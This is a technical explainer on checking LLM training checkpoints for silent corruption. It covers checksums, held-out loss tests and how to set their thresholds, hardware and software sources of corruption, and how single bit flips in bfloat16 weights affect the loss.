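# Checking Model States and Checkpoints for Corruption Against Trusted Data

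## What does it mean for a model state to agree with trusted data?

A large language model is a program whose output depends on its weights, billions of numbers set during training. At each step, the training program feeds the model a batch of text, measures how badly the model predicted it (the loss), calculates which direction to move each weight to lower the loss (the gradient), and adjusts every weight slightly. Large runs take hundreds of thousands of steps on thousands of chips over weeks or months. The program periodically saves a checkpoint, a copy of its current state, so that the run can restart from there after a crash.

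Numbers in a model state can become wrong without any error message. A chip can return a wrong product, a save can stop halfway, a bug can lose a counter, and an intruder can edit a file. The program keeps running because it accepts the wrong value as a valid number, and later steps build on it. A data-consistency check looks for such damage by running the model state on trusted data (examples whose content somebody has verified) and comparing the result with what an undamaged state should give.

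In symbols, let $S$ be the state, $D$ the trusted data, $f(S,D)$ some quantity calculated from both, such as the average loss, and $f^*$ the value that an undamaged state would produce. The state agrees with the data, as far as $f$ goes, when

$$|f(S,D) - f^*| \le \delta,$$

where $\delta$ is a tolerance for harmless variation such as rounding. If $\delta$ is too small, the check raises false alarms on healthy states. If it is too large, damaged states pass, and each of those is a miss. The awkward term is $f^*$. Nobody has the undamaged state to hand (if they did, they would use it), so $f^*$ has to come from a value recorded at save time, from a second copy of the model, or from doing the calculation again. The qualification "as far as $f$ goes" also matters: a state can agree with trusted data on the loss while parts of it that the loss never touches are garbage.

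### The parts of a training state

Someone who only wants to use a finished model needs just the weights. Continuing a run exactly takes more. Borrill (2026), in *Why Atomicity Matters to AI/ML Infrastructure*, lists six components, and the optimizer's own formula requires a seventh, the step counter:

- the weights $W$, which determine what the model outputs
- the first moment $m$, a running average of recent gradients
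- the second moment $v$, a running average of their squares
- gradient buffers $g$, where the program adds up gradients from several small batches before it makes one update
- the state of the random-number generator, which fixes every later random choice in the run
- the position in the data, without which a resumed run repeats or skips examples
- the step counter $t$, which also sets the learning rate when that follows a schedule

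The moments belong to the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. A common choice is AdamW. Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, derived it from the older Adam by separating weight decay, a steady pull of every weight toward zero, from the gradient calculation. With $g_t$ the gradient at step $t$, one AdamW update is

$$m_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\, g_t$$

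$$v_t = \beta_2 v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\, g_t^2$$

$$\hat m_t = \frac{m_t}{1-\beta_1^t}, \qquad \hat v_t = \frac{v_t}{1-\beta_2^t}$$

$$W_t = W_{t-1} - \eta\left(\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\epsilon} + \lambda W_{t-1}\right)$$

The defaults in PyTorch's *AdamW* documentation are a learning rate $\eta$ of 0.001, $\beta_1 = 0.9$, $\beta_2 = 0.999$, $\epsilon = 10^{-8}$ and a weight decay $\lambda$ of 0.01. With those values, $m$ averages over roughly the last ten gradients and $v$ over roughly the last thousand. Dividing $m$ by $\sqrt{v}$ adjusts each weight's step for the usual size of its gradients. Both averages start at zero, so they are too small early on, and the third line uses $t$ to correct this.

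Each weight has its own $m$ and its own $v$, so about two thirds of the numbers in a full checkpoint are moments. They don't affect the model's current outputs, only how it will change in training. The step counter is a single number, but losing it still does harm. If a run resumes with its old moments but with $t$ reset to 1, the bias correction multiplies $m$ by 10 and $\sqrt{v}$ by about 32, so the first step is roughly a third of its proper size.

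### Bytes, arithmetic and behavior

Someone loading a checkpoint may want to know whether storage returned the bytes that the training program wrote, whether the chips computed the checkpoint's values correctly, or whether the model behaves as it should on trusted data. It is easy to mistake a good answer to one of these questions for a good answer to all three.

A checksum can test whether a model file has the same bytes as the trusted original. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical case, in which a 32-billion-parameter model was trained partly on computers that outside contributors supplied. Trusted central machines updated the weights, and the contributors' machines used each new version to generate answers for the central machines to train on. Each contributor's machine downloaded the new weights in pieces through relay servers, put the pieces together,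 and computed a SHA-256 checksum, a 256-bit number that depends on every byte of the file. It then compared this checksum with the one the training machines had published. If the two differed, it discarded the file and moved on to the next checkpoint, because a second download would probably have finished too late to be useful.

Suppose one weight should equal 0.5 after an update. In bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in training, flipping one bit can turn 0.5 into 1.0. If that bit flips during the download, the checksums differ and the contributor's machine discards the file. But if it flips inside a training chip during the update, the training machine writes 1.0 to the file and computes the checksum from that file. Every contributor then confirms, with near certainty, that it has received 1.0. The checksum works correctly in both cases, but it can't detect the second error because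 it only compares the downloaded file with the training machine's file, and both contain 1.0.

Wang (2026) makes the same point about crash recovery in *SCOUT*, warning that "a byte-consistent checkpoint may already contain corrupted state". Wang therefore prefers certified checkpoints, in which replays have revealed no numerical error.

A checksum can also match on the wrong file. Pythia is a public family of language models whose checkpoints researchers use to study how abilities develop during training. *Lagged Coupling* (2026) reports that a widely mirrored copy of the 2.8-billion-parameter version had identical weights under different checkpoint labels. The files loaded normally and had the right size. The study found the problem by hashing the weights of every checkpoint and checking that no two training steps gave the same hash. This test needs no reference value, only the knowledge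 that training changes weights.

Checking whether the arithmetic was right requires repeating it. Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) did this with defective hardware in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*. They paired each of fifteen machines that had failed a cloud provider's tests with a healthy one, and trained identical models on both. A deterministic compiler fixed the order of operations, and the healthy machines all gave the same result for the same computation, so any difference within a pair was corruption. This reference is about as clean as one can hope for, but it requires twice the hardware and a training program free of the ordinary rounding differences that arise when chips add numbers in a varying order.

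A model can be wrong even when its bytes and arithmetic are correct. In *Plumbline*, Wen, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a bug in the code that loads OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b for further training. The code transposed (swapped the rows and columns of) one weight matrix in each of the model's 32 experts, the sub-networks among which the model routes its input. The chips ran this code correctly, and no shape check failed because the matrices are square. Training started at a loss of 17.08, compared with 1.48 when the model is loaded correctly. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right token, so 1.48 corresponds to a typical probability of about 23%, and 17.08 to about one in 26 million, which is worse than picking tokens at random.

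Comparing the starting loss with its expected value would have caught this immediately. The check that ran tested only whether training was stable, and the run passed because the loss fell steadily from its implausible starting value.

Conversely, a model state can contain a wrong value and still behave correctly, as far as anyone can measure. For example, one slightly wrong weight among billions may leave the loss unchanged.

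### Where corruption comes from

Storage and transfer are the most familiar source of corruption. Different machines write the many pieces of a large model's checkpoint, and a crash partway through can leave it with pieces from different steps. Borrill estimates that a 70-billion-parameter model on a large cluster has at least 4,000 separately saved pieces. If each one succeeds independently with probability 0.9999, the chance that all of them do is $0.9999^{4000}$, or about 67%. This calculation is more useful as an illustration of scale than as a forecast, because it leaves out the remedy Borrill himself proposes, a coordinator that waits for every piece before it accepts the checkpoint. He also argues that correlated failures would make matters worse, but they seem to raise the chance of a complete save, because pieces that tend to fail together also tend to succeed together.

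Storage faults are comparatively easy to catch because storage systems have error-correcting codes and integrity checks, as Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *TrainSDC*. A momentary fault in arithmetic leaves no trace except a wrong result. This is called silent data corruption (SDC), in which hardware produces a wrong value without signaling an error. Error-correcting memory does not help much, because it stores the wrong result just as it would a correct one. The usual codes correct one flipped bit in stored data and detect two, but do not cover errors that occur during computation, as Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) explain in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*.

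Testing chips on arrival is not enough either. In *SDCs in the Wild*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 23 defective GPUs from ByteDance's clusters. Only a quarter of the faults showed up in tests before deployment, and 40% appeared after around a year of service.

Software bugs may well be the most common source, although nobody has counted both on the same runs. Wen and colleagues checked three training frameworks with five recent models at Amazon in September and October 2026 and found 61 problems, 32 of them silent. In five cases, all silent, a resumed run started from a state that differed from the checkpoint. One was a lost step count like the one described above. It shifted the loss after the restart by as much as 3.7% compared with training straight through. Ordinary variation can't explain a gap of that size, because repeating the training without a restart changed the loss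 by no more than 0.02%. The test that found all five cases compares each machine's state right after the save with its state after loading, bit by bit.

Software bugs and chip faults can cause similar symptoms. The AI company Poolside compares hashes across machines during training, mainly to catch defective GPUs. Its *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) notes that the comparison also exposed errors in the company's own distributed training code.

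Chip faults occur regardless of how a model is tested, but an attacker who knows the test can look for a change that doesn't affect the tested quantity. An attacker who can rewrite both the file and its published checksum can defeat the checksum too. The INTELLECT-2 project let strangers contribute computing power, so Jaghouar and colleagues kept weight updates on their own machines and verified what the strangers sent back.

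### Two kinds of trusted data

Held-out examples are texts that the model never trains on. A model state can be checked by running the model on these texts and comparing the loss with its expected value. Borrill suggests doing this once after every recovery from a checkpoint, using a value recorded when the program saved the checkpoint.

Recorded training batches are the examples the model trained on, kept in the order they were used. With these batches, unlike with held-out text, one can rerun training from an earlier checkpoint to see whether it leads to the later one, and test whether the model shows signs of having learned from those particular batches. An exact rerun also needs the same random-number state and software, so these must be recorded too.

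Setting either kind of data aside does not make it trustworthy. Before text reaches the model, code splits it into tokens and marks which tokens count toward the loss. Of the 61 problems that Wen and colleagues found, 12 were in this code, and 11 of those were silent. For the model GLM-5.3-Flash, the code left out the token that ends a reply, so training never taught the model to stop. A held-out test that used the same code would leave out the same token both when recording the expected loss and when measuring it again, so the two values would match despite the bug. Wen and colleagues adopt the rule that the reference must never come from the code under test.

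### How often hardware corruption turns up

The best-known figures on silent data corruption are now dated. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta attributed six of 419 unexpected interruptions, or 1.4%, to silent data corruption during 54 days of training a 405-billion-parameter model on about 16,000 GPUs. In *Gemini* (2023), Google wrote that it could expect such an event to affect training every week or two at the scale of those models. Later papers sometimes cite this expectation as an observed rate. Google reported measurements in *Gemini 2.5* (2025). It re-ran about 0.25% of training steps because it suspected corruption, and 6% of those re-runs revealed genuine hardware corruption. That is about one step in 6,700, though a single bad chip can corrupt many steps.

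Meta's count works out to about one incident per 3.5 million GPU-hours. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports 18 incidents in 35 million GPU-hours at ByteDance with a dedicated detector running, which is nearly twice Meta's rate. All of these numbers are lower bounds because they exclude corruption that nobody noticed.

### What each test reads

A test can detect only faults that affect the values it checks. *ATTUNE* (2026) describes a system for speeding up training that compares the loss at the first step of a run with the expected value. Shifting the labels by one token raised that loss by more than 150%, and the system rejected the run. Skipping the operation that combines gradients from different chips left the loss unchanged, because that fault affects only the update, which comes after the first loss is computed. The table organizes the main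 tests by what each one checks.

| Test | What it compares | What it reads |
|---|---|---|
| Checksum | The file's hash with the hash recorded at save time | Every byte in the file, whatever it means |
| Save-and-resume comparison | The state after loading with the state at the save, bit by bit | Every part that the program restores |
| Held-out loss | The loss on held-out examples with a recorded value, or with another state's loss on the same examples | Weights |
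| Memorization score | The mean held-out loss with the loss on a given training example | Weights |
| Update screening | The effect of a proposed update on trusted examples with the effect of a sound one | Weights and the incoming update |
| Replica comparison | Copies of the model that should be identical | Weights, and moments where the copies share them |
| Numerical alarms | Current loss or gradient size with recent values | Summary figures from the live run |
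| Replay | A second run of recorded steps with the original result | All parts that affect those steps |

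## How does a held-out loss test work, and where should its threshold lie?

The held-out loss test that Borrill proposes for every recovery from a checkpoint has three steps:

1. Load the checkpoint and run one forward pass on a held-out batch. The model predicts the text and the program computes the loss, but no weights change.
2. Compare this loss with the value that the program recorded when it saved the checkpoint.
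3. If the two differ by more than a threshold $\delta$, flag the checkpoint as possibly inconsistent and fall back to an earlier one.

The test takes little compute, since a forward pass needs about a third as much as a training step on the same tokens. It should flag losses that are too low as well as too high, because a loss well below the recorded value may mean that the program has loaded the wrong checkpoint. Borrill gives no value for $\delta$.

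*Reversible Foundations* (Shravan, 2026) describes a loading error that such a test could catch. While expanding a trained 9-billion-parameter model into a 120-billion-parameter one, the conversion program saved many weights under names that the larger model did not use. The loader skipped those weights, left the corresponding parts of the model at random starting values, and reported success. The file existed and had the right size, the parameter count was correct, and training began with a finite loss. The only symptom was a first-step loss of about 2.95, compared with about 2.55 after Shravan fixed the conversion. Shravan remarks that a gap of this size looks like initialization noise unless someone is watching for it. Telling whether it is noise requires knowing how much a healthy model's loss varies.

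### Deriving the threshold

Let $\ell_i$ be the model's loss on sequence $i$, and let $s$ be the standard deviation of these losses. Some texts are much easier to predict than others, so the average loss over $n$ sequences depends on which ones are in the batch. The standard error of this average, its typical distance from the average over all such text, is $s/\sqrt{n}$.

Suppose the program draws one batch when it saves the checkpoint and another when it loads it. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (a different Wang from the author of SCOUT), gives the standard formula for comparing two such averages. With the same $s$ for both, it becomes

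$$SE_{\text{unpaired}} = \sqrt{\frac{s^2}{n}+\frac{s^2}{n}} = s\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}.$$

For 1,000 sequences and an illustrative $s$ of 0.5, this is about 0.022. A healthy checkpoint's loss would typically differ from its recorded value by that much.

Now suppose the program uses the same batch both times. Let $a_i$ be the loss on sequence $i$ at the save, $b_i$ the loss after loading, and $d_i = b_i - a_i$. Then

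$$\mathrm{Var}(d) = \mathrm{Var}(a)+\mathrm{Var}(b)-2\,\mathrm{Cov}(a,b), \qquad SE_{\text{paired}} = \frac{s_d}{\sqrt{n}},$$

where $s_d$ is the standard deviation of the differences. A sequence that was hard before the save is just as hard after loading, so the covariance cancels nearly all of the variance. If $s_d$ is 0.01, the standard error is about 0.0003, or 70 times smaller than before. Matching that with separate batches would take five million sequences in each.

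An $s$ of 0.5 is a little high but realistic. *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (Ajroldi, Onuțu and colleagues, 2026) estimates a standard error of 0.00063 for a 50-million-parameter model on 204,800 held-out sequences of about 4,000 tokens, which implies an $s$ of about 0.29.

The threshold is then some multiple of the standard error. If the errors follow a normal distribution, a healthy checkpoint's loss differs from its recorded value by more than 1.96 standard errors 5% of the time. That is too often for a test that runs at every restart. Over the 419 unexpected interruptions of Meta's Llama 3 run, it would have rejected about 21 good checkpoints, each time losing the training done since the previous checkpoint. A threshold of four standard errors lowers the false alarm rate to about one in 16,000 and sets $\delta$ at 0.0013 for the paired test and 0.09 for the unpaired one.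 Shravan's gap of 0.4 exceeds both, but an error that raises the loss by 0.02 would fail only the paired test.

Wen and colleagues also settled on a factor of four, in a check that compares one step's gradients with a reference calculation. They measured the ordinary variation between repeated runs and between number formats, and allowed differences of up to four times the larger of the two. Healthy set-ups reached at most 3.44 times this noise level, and those that failed because of a known defect started at 4.35, so the gap between the two groups was small.

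The program should estimate $s_d$ by reloading checkpoints known to be healthy, because damage can inflate the spread along with the mean. Suppose a fault raises the loss by 1.0 on ten of the 1,000 sequences and leaves the rest unchanged. The mean rises by 0.01, which is 32 standard errors when $s_d$ comes from healthy checkpoints. But if the program estimates $s_d$ from the damaged model's own differences, it gets about 0.1 instead of 0.01, so the same shift is only 3.2 standard errors and the model passes.

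The same example is a reason to record the loss on every sequence along with the average, to catch changes that cancel in the mean. A thousand extra numbers take up almost no space. Wen and colleagues also apply their limit to the worst document's loss.

Benchmark scores would be a much weaker test. A model's answers to benchmark questions usually involve random sampling, so its score varies even on a fixed set of questions, whereas computing the loss on a given text involves no sampling. Wang calculates that on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models must differ by 11 percentage points for an unpaired comparison to reach the usual 5% significance level. Pairing the results by question lowers this to 8 points, and also averaging over repeated answers lowers it to between 2 and 4.

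### What still varies on the same batch

A threshold of zero would be too strict, because the same weights and text often give slightly different losses. Computers round after each addition, so $(a+b)+c$ can differ slightly from $a+(b+c)$. A GPU splits a long sum among many threads and then combines the partial results, so the rounding can depend on how it divides the work. *God Does Not Play Dice* (2026) explains that a different batch size can change this division, or even make the GPU use a different kernel (the small program that carries out an operation on the chip). Truly random ordering is uncommon in the forward pass of modern language models, so an unchanged set-up will usually reproduce its result.

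The set-up tends to change at a restart. The run may continue on fewer GPUs, on a newer type of chip, or with the model divided differently among machines. A different batch size alone can also change the result. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) tested cuBLAS, NVIDIA's standard library for matrix multiplication, on one fixed row of input while varying the number of other rows in the batch. The result for that row differed from its single-row value at eleven of twelve batch sizes, on every GPU and matrix shape in the test. The checking program should therefore keep both the text and the batch size fixed.

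The size of these differences depends on the number format. Numbers in bfloat16 have only two to three significant decimal digits. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that, in this format, the probability of the model's top token varied with average standard deviations of roughly 0.002 to 0.006 when the GPU set-up changed. For a token with a probability of one half, a change of 0.004 moves the loss by 0.008. If these errors were independent across the 4,000 tokens of a sequence, the error in the average loss would be about 0.0001, far below the 0.01 assumed above. But the tokens share a context, so the errors are probably not independent, and it is better to measure the spread than to calculate it.

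The measurement may also reveal a constant shift between two set-ups, which a larger batch does not reduce. If a healthy checkpoint's loss differs by $b$ on average between the old set-up and the new one, the threshold becomes

$$\delta = |b| + k\,\frac{s_d}{\sqrt{n}},$$

with $k$ around four. (Subtracting $b$ from the gap first would be tighter, provided that $b$ is well known.) Rounding can also enter at the save. If the file holds a rounded copy of the weights, the program should compute the recorded loss from the rounded copy too.

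Some training teams eliminate the variation. The *LongCat-Flash-Omni Technical Report* (2025) describes a framework in which all computation, communication and data handling are deterministic, so repeated experiments give the same loss to the last bit. Its matrix kernels do not split long sums, which keeps results the same when the batch size or the distribution across machines changes. *CertiSum* (2026) also makes training identical across chip vendors. In a test, an 8-billion-parameter model was trained for 200 steps on NVIDIA and AMD hardware with different GPU counts, and the final weights and optimizer states had matching hashes.

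Higher precision can make held-out losses nearly reproducible without special kernels. Tran and Dang (2026), in *Cross-Stack Validation of Language-Model Training*, loaded the same small model into two training programs that share no code. With 32-bit arithmetic, both gave a held-out loss of 3.672389.

If the check runs on deterministic kernels in an unchanged set-up, any difference is grounds for rejecting the checkpoint. Deterministic kernels are slower, though. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) reports that one effort to fix the order of additions reduced matrix-multiplication speed by about 20%. That slowdown is large over months of training but negligible for a single forward pass, and the program can switch to the slower kernels for the check alone.

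### What the recorded value can't reveal

Let $S^*$ be the state that the run would have reached without any damage, $S$ the state in memory at the save, and $S'$ the state after loading. With $L$ for the loss on the trusted batch, the total effect of damage is

$$L(S')-L(S^*) = \big[L(S')-L(S)\big] + \big[L(S)-L(S^*)\big].$$

Borrill's test measures only the first bracket, so it finds errors in saving, storing and loading but nothing earlier. If a faulty chip corrupted the weights a thousand steps before the save, the recorded loss and the loss after loading both include the effect, so they agree however bad the damage is. Wang's SCOUT uses replays to check for earlier damage. In models with experts, a checkpoint can still contain corruption that one round of replays did not test, so SCOUT certifies the checkpoint only after a second round, run after the capture, also passes.

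Even the first bracket depends on when the program computes the recorded value. If it uses the live weights in memory, the comparison covers the whole path to storage and back. If it computes the loss from the saved file, an error in writing that file affects both numbers and goes unnoticed.

The recorded value must also come from the same training step as the checkpoint. *Checkpoint Reload Explains Most of the Measured State Gap* (2026) investigated a discrepancy between values stored during training and values recomputed from the reloaded model. The program had stored values from the last weights of the run, then reloaded the best weights from an earlier step. Using the same weights for both removed about 90% of the discrepancy. A held-out loss test with the same mistake would keep rejecting sound checkpoints.

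A correctly labeled loss value can catch a mix-up that a checksum misses. *Lagged Coupling* cites a community report that some of the mislabeled Pythia files were identical from step 0 to step 6,300. An untrained model that picks evenly among Pythia's roughly 50,000 tokens has a loss of about 10.8, and a few thousand steps of training lower this substantially, so a list of the expected loss at each step would have exposed the duplicates.

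### Expected losses for earlier damage

Estimating the second bracket requires an estimate of $L(S^*)$, the loss that an undamaged run would have. One way to estimate it is to fit a curve to the held-out losses of recent checkpoints and extend it to the current one. The training team then compares the gap between the measured loss and the curve with the usual scatter around the curve.

Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, offer some support for using this scatter as a noise estimate. They trained twenty 1-billion-parameter models, varying the random starting weights in ten and the data order in the other ten. Across benchmarks, the scatter among a single run's final checkpoints correlated strongly with the variation between runs ($R^2$ of 0.82 for starting weights and 0.86 for data order). This correlation doesn't mean that the two amounts are equal.

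A loss curve fitted before a change in learning rate would give the wrong expected loss after it. Ajroldi and colleagues lowered the learning rate over the last fifth of each run, which reduced the loss by an amount that depended on model size, amount of data, batch size and original learning rate. A trend also can't reveal damage that came before the first checkpoint in the fit, because the curve then starts from damaged values.

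The other source is a parallel run, a second training run with the same recipe. Healthy runs differ because of their random starting weights and data order:

- Ajroldi and colleagues found a standard deviation of 0.0027 among five 50-million-parameter models, and up to three times as much with higher learning rates or smaller batches.
- *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports 0.0082 among five 300-million-parameter models.
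- *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) reports between 0.0002 and 0.0032 for a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on three different samples of text, though three runs give only a rough estimate.

When the reference is a single run, both runs contribute noise, so the standard deviation of the gap is $\sqrt{2}$ times these figures. The table compares thresholds using this standard deviation, and its batch rows assume the 1,000 sequences from the worked example.

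| Reference value | Standard deviation of a healthy gap | Threshold at four standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded, same batch, deterministic and unchanged set-up | 0 | 0 |
| Recorded, same batch, changed set-up | 0.0003 | 0.0013 |
| Parallel run, 50-million-parameter model | 0.0038 | 0.015 |
| Parallel run, 300-million-parameter model | 0.012 | 0.046 |
| Recorded, different batch | 0.022 | 0.09 |

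A threshold of 0.015 misses much corruption. In *LayerCheck* (2026), for example, runs that resumed from a mixture of weights from different steps had losses that stayed within 0.0024 of an uninterrupted run's.

Parallel runs agree more closely if they have more in common. Tran and Dang fine-tuned the same model from the same starting point in their two programs. Over 42 evaluations, the held-out losses differed by 0.134% on average, or about 0.003, and by 0.316% at most. They take the difference's 12 sign changes as evidence against a systematic error, but these don't rule one out. I would expect about 20 changes from independent noise, and the average signed difference of −0.078% is 3.7 standard errors from zero if the evaluations are independent. The evaluations probably aren't independent, since neighboring ones tend to err in the same direction, so the case for a real difference is weaker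 than that figure suggests.

For the largest models, the parallel run is mostly impractical because it takes as much compute as the run it is meant to check. The remaining options are to compare the held-out loss with its earlier trend or to replay a short stretch of training.

### Choosing the trusted batch

A paired test needs few sequences to keep noise low. Coverage is the stronger reason to use a large batch, because a damaged part of the model affects the loss only if some text in the batch uses that part.

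Suppose 1% of the 1,000 sequences are in a rare language, and a fault raises the loss on them by 0.1. The overall average rises by 0.001, just under the threshold of 0.0013. A separate test on those ten sequences has a standard error of about 0.003 and a threshold of about 0.013, so it catches the fault easily. Testing each domain separately creates more chances for a false alarm. With twenty independent domains and a limit of 1.96 standard errors, a healthy checkpoint has a 64% chance of failing at least one test. With a limit of four standard errors, that chance falls to about 0.1%.

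Shravan tracks held-out loss by domain, including code and Indian languages, and his experience suggests that rare domains need deliberate protection. The automatic system that selected his training data compared candidates with a mostly English reference sample and consistently ranked code and Indian-language text too low, so he had to reserve a share of every batch for them. Someone who picks trusted examples for their general quality could easily end up with the same bias.

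Models with many experts need extra care, because each token passes through only a few of them. In one of Shravan's early trials, 168 of 460 experts went dead within the first few hundred steps, meaning the model hardly ever sent them tokens. No text can test an expert that the model never uses, but the program can at least record which experts the trusted batch reaches.

The batch should be stored as token numbers, with a checksum, so that a change in text processing doesn't look like damage to the weights. In Tran and Dang's study, a small mismatch in how two programs formatted clinical text moved the held-out loss by 0.15, about 500 times as much as the arithmetic errors they found. But stored tokens leave the text-processing code untested, so that code needs its own check.

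Contamination, in which held-out text ends up in the training data, does little harm to Borrill's test because both measurements use the same weights. If the model has memorized a passage, both losses are low, so even training text would work for this comparison. Contamination is a problem when the measured loss is compared with an expected loss, because memorization lowers the measured loss and can hide a rise caused by damage. The trusted batch should therefore share no documents with the training data, as in *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*. Holding out passages is not enough if other parts of the same documents remain in the training data.

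### When the checking machine is faulty

A defective chip can produce a wrong loss from a sound checkpoint. The program then falls back to earlier checkpoints, tests them on the same chip, and may reject the whole archive. Before rejecting a checkpoint, it should run the same batch on a second machine. If both machines measure the same gap, the checkpoint is probably at fault. If they disagree, one of the machines is at fault.

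A faulty machine can also appear healthy. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* describes one whose arithmetic errors drove the overall gradient size up to around a million. The same machine had shown only subtle symptoms in earlier runs, because the numbers passing through those models were smaller. A test on an undemanding batch might have missed the fault. Poolside stress-tests every machine before it joins a run, which lowers the risk but can't rule out a fault that develops later.

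Which checks can detect a loading error also depends on how the cluster loads the checkpoint. At Poolside, one replica reads the file and sends the weights to all the others. If that replica misreads a value, every copy contains the same error, so comparing hashes across replicas doesn't reveal it, but comparing the held-out loss with a recorded value still can. On clusters where each replica reads the file itself, comparing hashes can reveal a misread by one replica, while a forward pass on one replica tests only that replica's copy.

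### Checks in published training reports

Training reports from 2025 and 2026 describe many checks of this kind, but it is hard to find one that compares held-out loss with a recorded value at every production restart. Most of the checks take place before a run or after a change of hardware. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) treats a move to another cluster like any other change to training. It describes comparing the forward pass and gradients of new kernels with those of a reference version, and looking for spikes in loss or gradient size as signs of corruption on new hardware. *SIGMA* (2025), a training system for newly introduced chips, tests each component against results from established hardware before every training session. The *Training Report of TeleChat3-MoE* (2025) describes a project on thousands of devices in which the loss diverged substantially between hardware platforms.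 The team found and fixed the cause before the main run began.

Checks on resuming usually compare a restarted run with an uninterrupted one. *Checkmate* (2025), a system for frequent checkpointing, trained an image model for 500 steps, stopping and restoring it at every second step, and its loss curve matched that of an uninterrupted run. Wen and colleagues cite a rule from NVIDIA's Megatron-Bridge software that a resumed run's loss must stay within 1% of the uninterrupted run's. At a loss of 2, this allows a gap of 0.02, about fifteen times the paired threshold above. That tolerance is loose for a test of loading alone, but a resumed run also includes new training steps, which add noise.

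Wen and colleagues add a precaution against errors like Shravan's. Before loading a checkpoint, they fill every parameter with NaN ("not a number"). If the loader skips a parameter, it stays NaN, and any calculation that uses it also returns NaN. The forward pass then gives no valid loss, so they can detect the error without judging whether a gap of 0.4 is noise.

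## How much damage can leave the loss looking normal?

A held-out loss test flags a checkpoint when damage moves the loss by more than the threshold, about 0.0013 in the worked example above. The amount of damage to the weights poorly predicts whether this will happen. Removing thousands of the largest weights barely affects some language models, yet removing one particular weight makes them produce gibberish.

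### Steep and flat directions

Let $w$ be the list of all the model's weights and $d$ the error that damage adds to it. If the error is small, a second-order Taylor expansion gives the change in loss on the trusted batch:

$$L(w+d)-L(w) \approx g\cdot d + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d^\top H d.$$

Here $g$ is the gradient at $w$, and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how quickly the gradient changes as the weights move (the curvature). If $d$ has length $r$ and points along a direction with curvature $\lambda$, the second term is $\frac{1}{2}\lambda r^2$.

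Suppose the gradient is small enough to ignore, as it roughly is late in training. An error of length 0.1 along a direction with curvature 10 raises the loss by $\frac{1}{2}\times 10\times 0.1^2 = 0.05$, almost 40 times the threshold. Along a direction with curvature 0.001, an error of the same length raises the loss by 0.000005, which no practical test would notice. The longest error that passes a threshold $\delta$ is

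$$r_{\max} = \sqrt{\frac{2\delta}{\lambda}},$$

or 0.016 in the steep direction and 1.6 in the flat one.

The loss of a trained network typically curves steeply in a few directions and is nearly flat in a vast number of others, so random damage lies mostly in the flat directions. An error of length $r$ in a random direction among $N$ weights raises the loss on average by $\frac{1}{2}r^2$ times the average curvature, $\mathrm{tr}(H)/N$, where $H$ is the Hessian of the loss. If a model has a billion weights, with curvature 10 in 100 directions and 0.001 in all the others, the average curvature is 0.001001. A random error then raises the loss, on average, by almost exactly as much as an error of the same length in a flat direction.

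Further training makes the remaining damage even harder to find, because it repairs the errors that affect the loss and leaves the others in place. A loss test is therefore most likely to detect damage soon after the fault. Plain gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ multiplies an error in a direction with curvature $\lambda$ by about $1-\eta\lambda$ at every step. With $\eta = 0.01$, an error in a direction with curvature 10 shrinks by 10% per step and is almost gone after 100 steps. If the curvature is 0.001, 99.9% of the error remains after the same 100 steps. AdamW rescales each weight's step, so the numbers differ, but the tendency should be similar.

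Both $g$ and $H$ depend on the text in the trusted batch. A direction that is flat for English prose may be steep for code, which is another reason to test several domains. The expansion holds only for small errors, but a single flipped bit can cause a very large one.

### One flipped bit

A bfloat16 number has one sign bit, eight exponent bits and seven bits for its remaining digits (the mantissa). Its value is

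$$(-1)^s\times 2^{E-127}\times\left(1+\frac{M}{128}\right),$$

where $s$ is the sign bit and $E$ and $M$ are the whole numbers that the exponent and mantissa bits spell out. Flipping the lowest exponent bit doubles or halves the value. Flipping the next ones changes it by a factor of 4, 16, 256 and so on, up to $2^{128}$ for the top bit. For a weight of 0.02, $E$ is 121, or 01111001 in binary, and the sixteen possible flips have these results:

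| Flipped bit | New value |
|---|---|
| Top exponent bit | about $7\times10^{36}$ |
| Any of the next four exponent bits | 0.00008 or less |
| Sixth exponent bit | 0.32 |
| Seventh exponent bit | 0.08 |
| Lowest exponent bit | 0.01 |
| Any of the seven mantissa bits | between 0.016 and 0.028 |
| Sign bit | −0.02 |

Flipping the top exponent bit changes the weight to $7\times10^{36}$, which makes the loss enormous or undefined. The other fifteen flips change the weight by at most 0.30, which raises the loss by less than 0.00005 if the curvature along this weight is 0.001. The top exponent bit is 0 in every number smaller than 2, including nearly all the weights of a typical model, so one of the sixteen possible flips in such a weight ruins the loss and most of the others have no noticeable effect on it.

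Experiments on older networks are consistent with this. *Terminal Brain Damage* (2019) flipped individual bits in 19 image-recognition models, including every bit of every parameter in eight small models for handwritten digits, and traced the harm to drastic jumps in a parameter's value. In *Understanding Soft Error Sensitivity of Deep Learning Models and Frameworks* (2021), Rojas, Perez and colleagues flipped bits in saved checkpoints and resumed training from them. Dozens of flips often had minimal effect on the accuracy of models popular at the time.

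Oak Ridge National Laboratory, where part of the team worked, says in its summary of the study that the models are extremely resilient as long as one crucial bit of the number format stays intact. This is presumably the top exponent bit. A random flip in a 32-bit number has a 1 in 32 chance of hitting that bit, so 24 random flips have a 53% chance of hitting it at least once. The tolerance for dozens of flips is therefore better understood as a tolerance for flips that miss the crucial bit.

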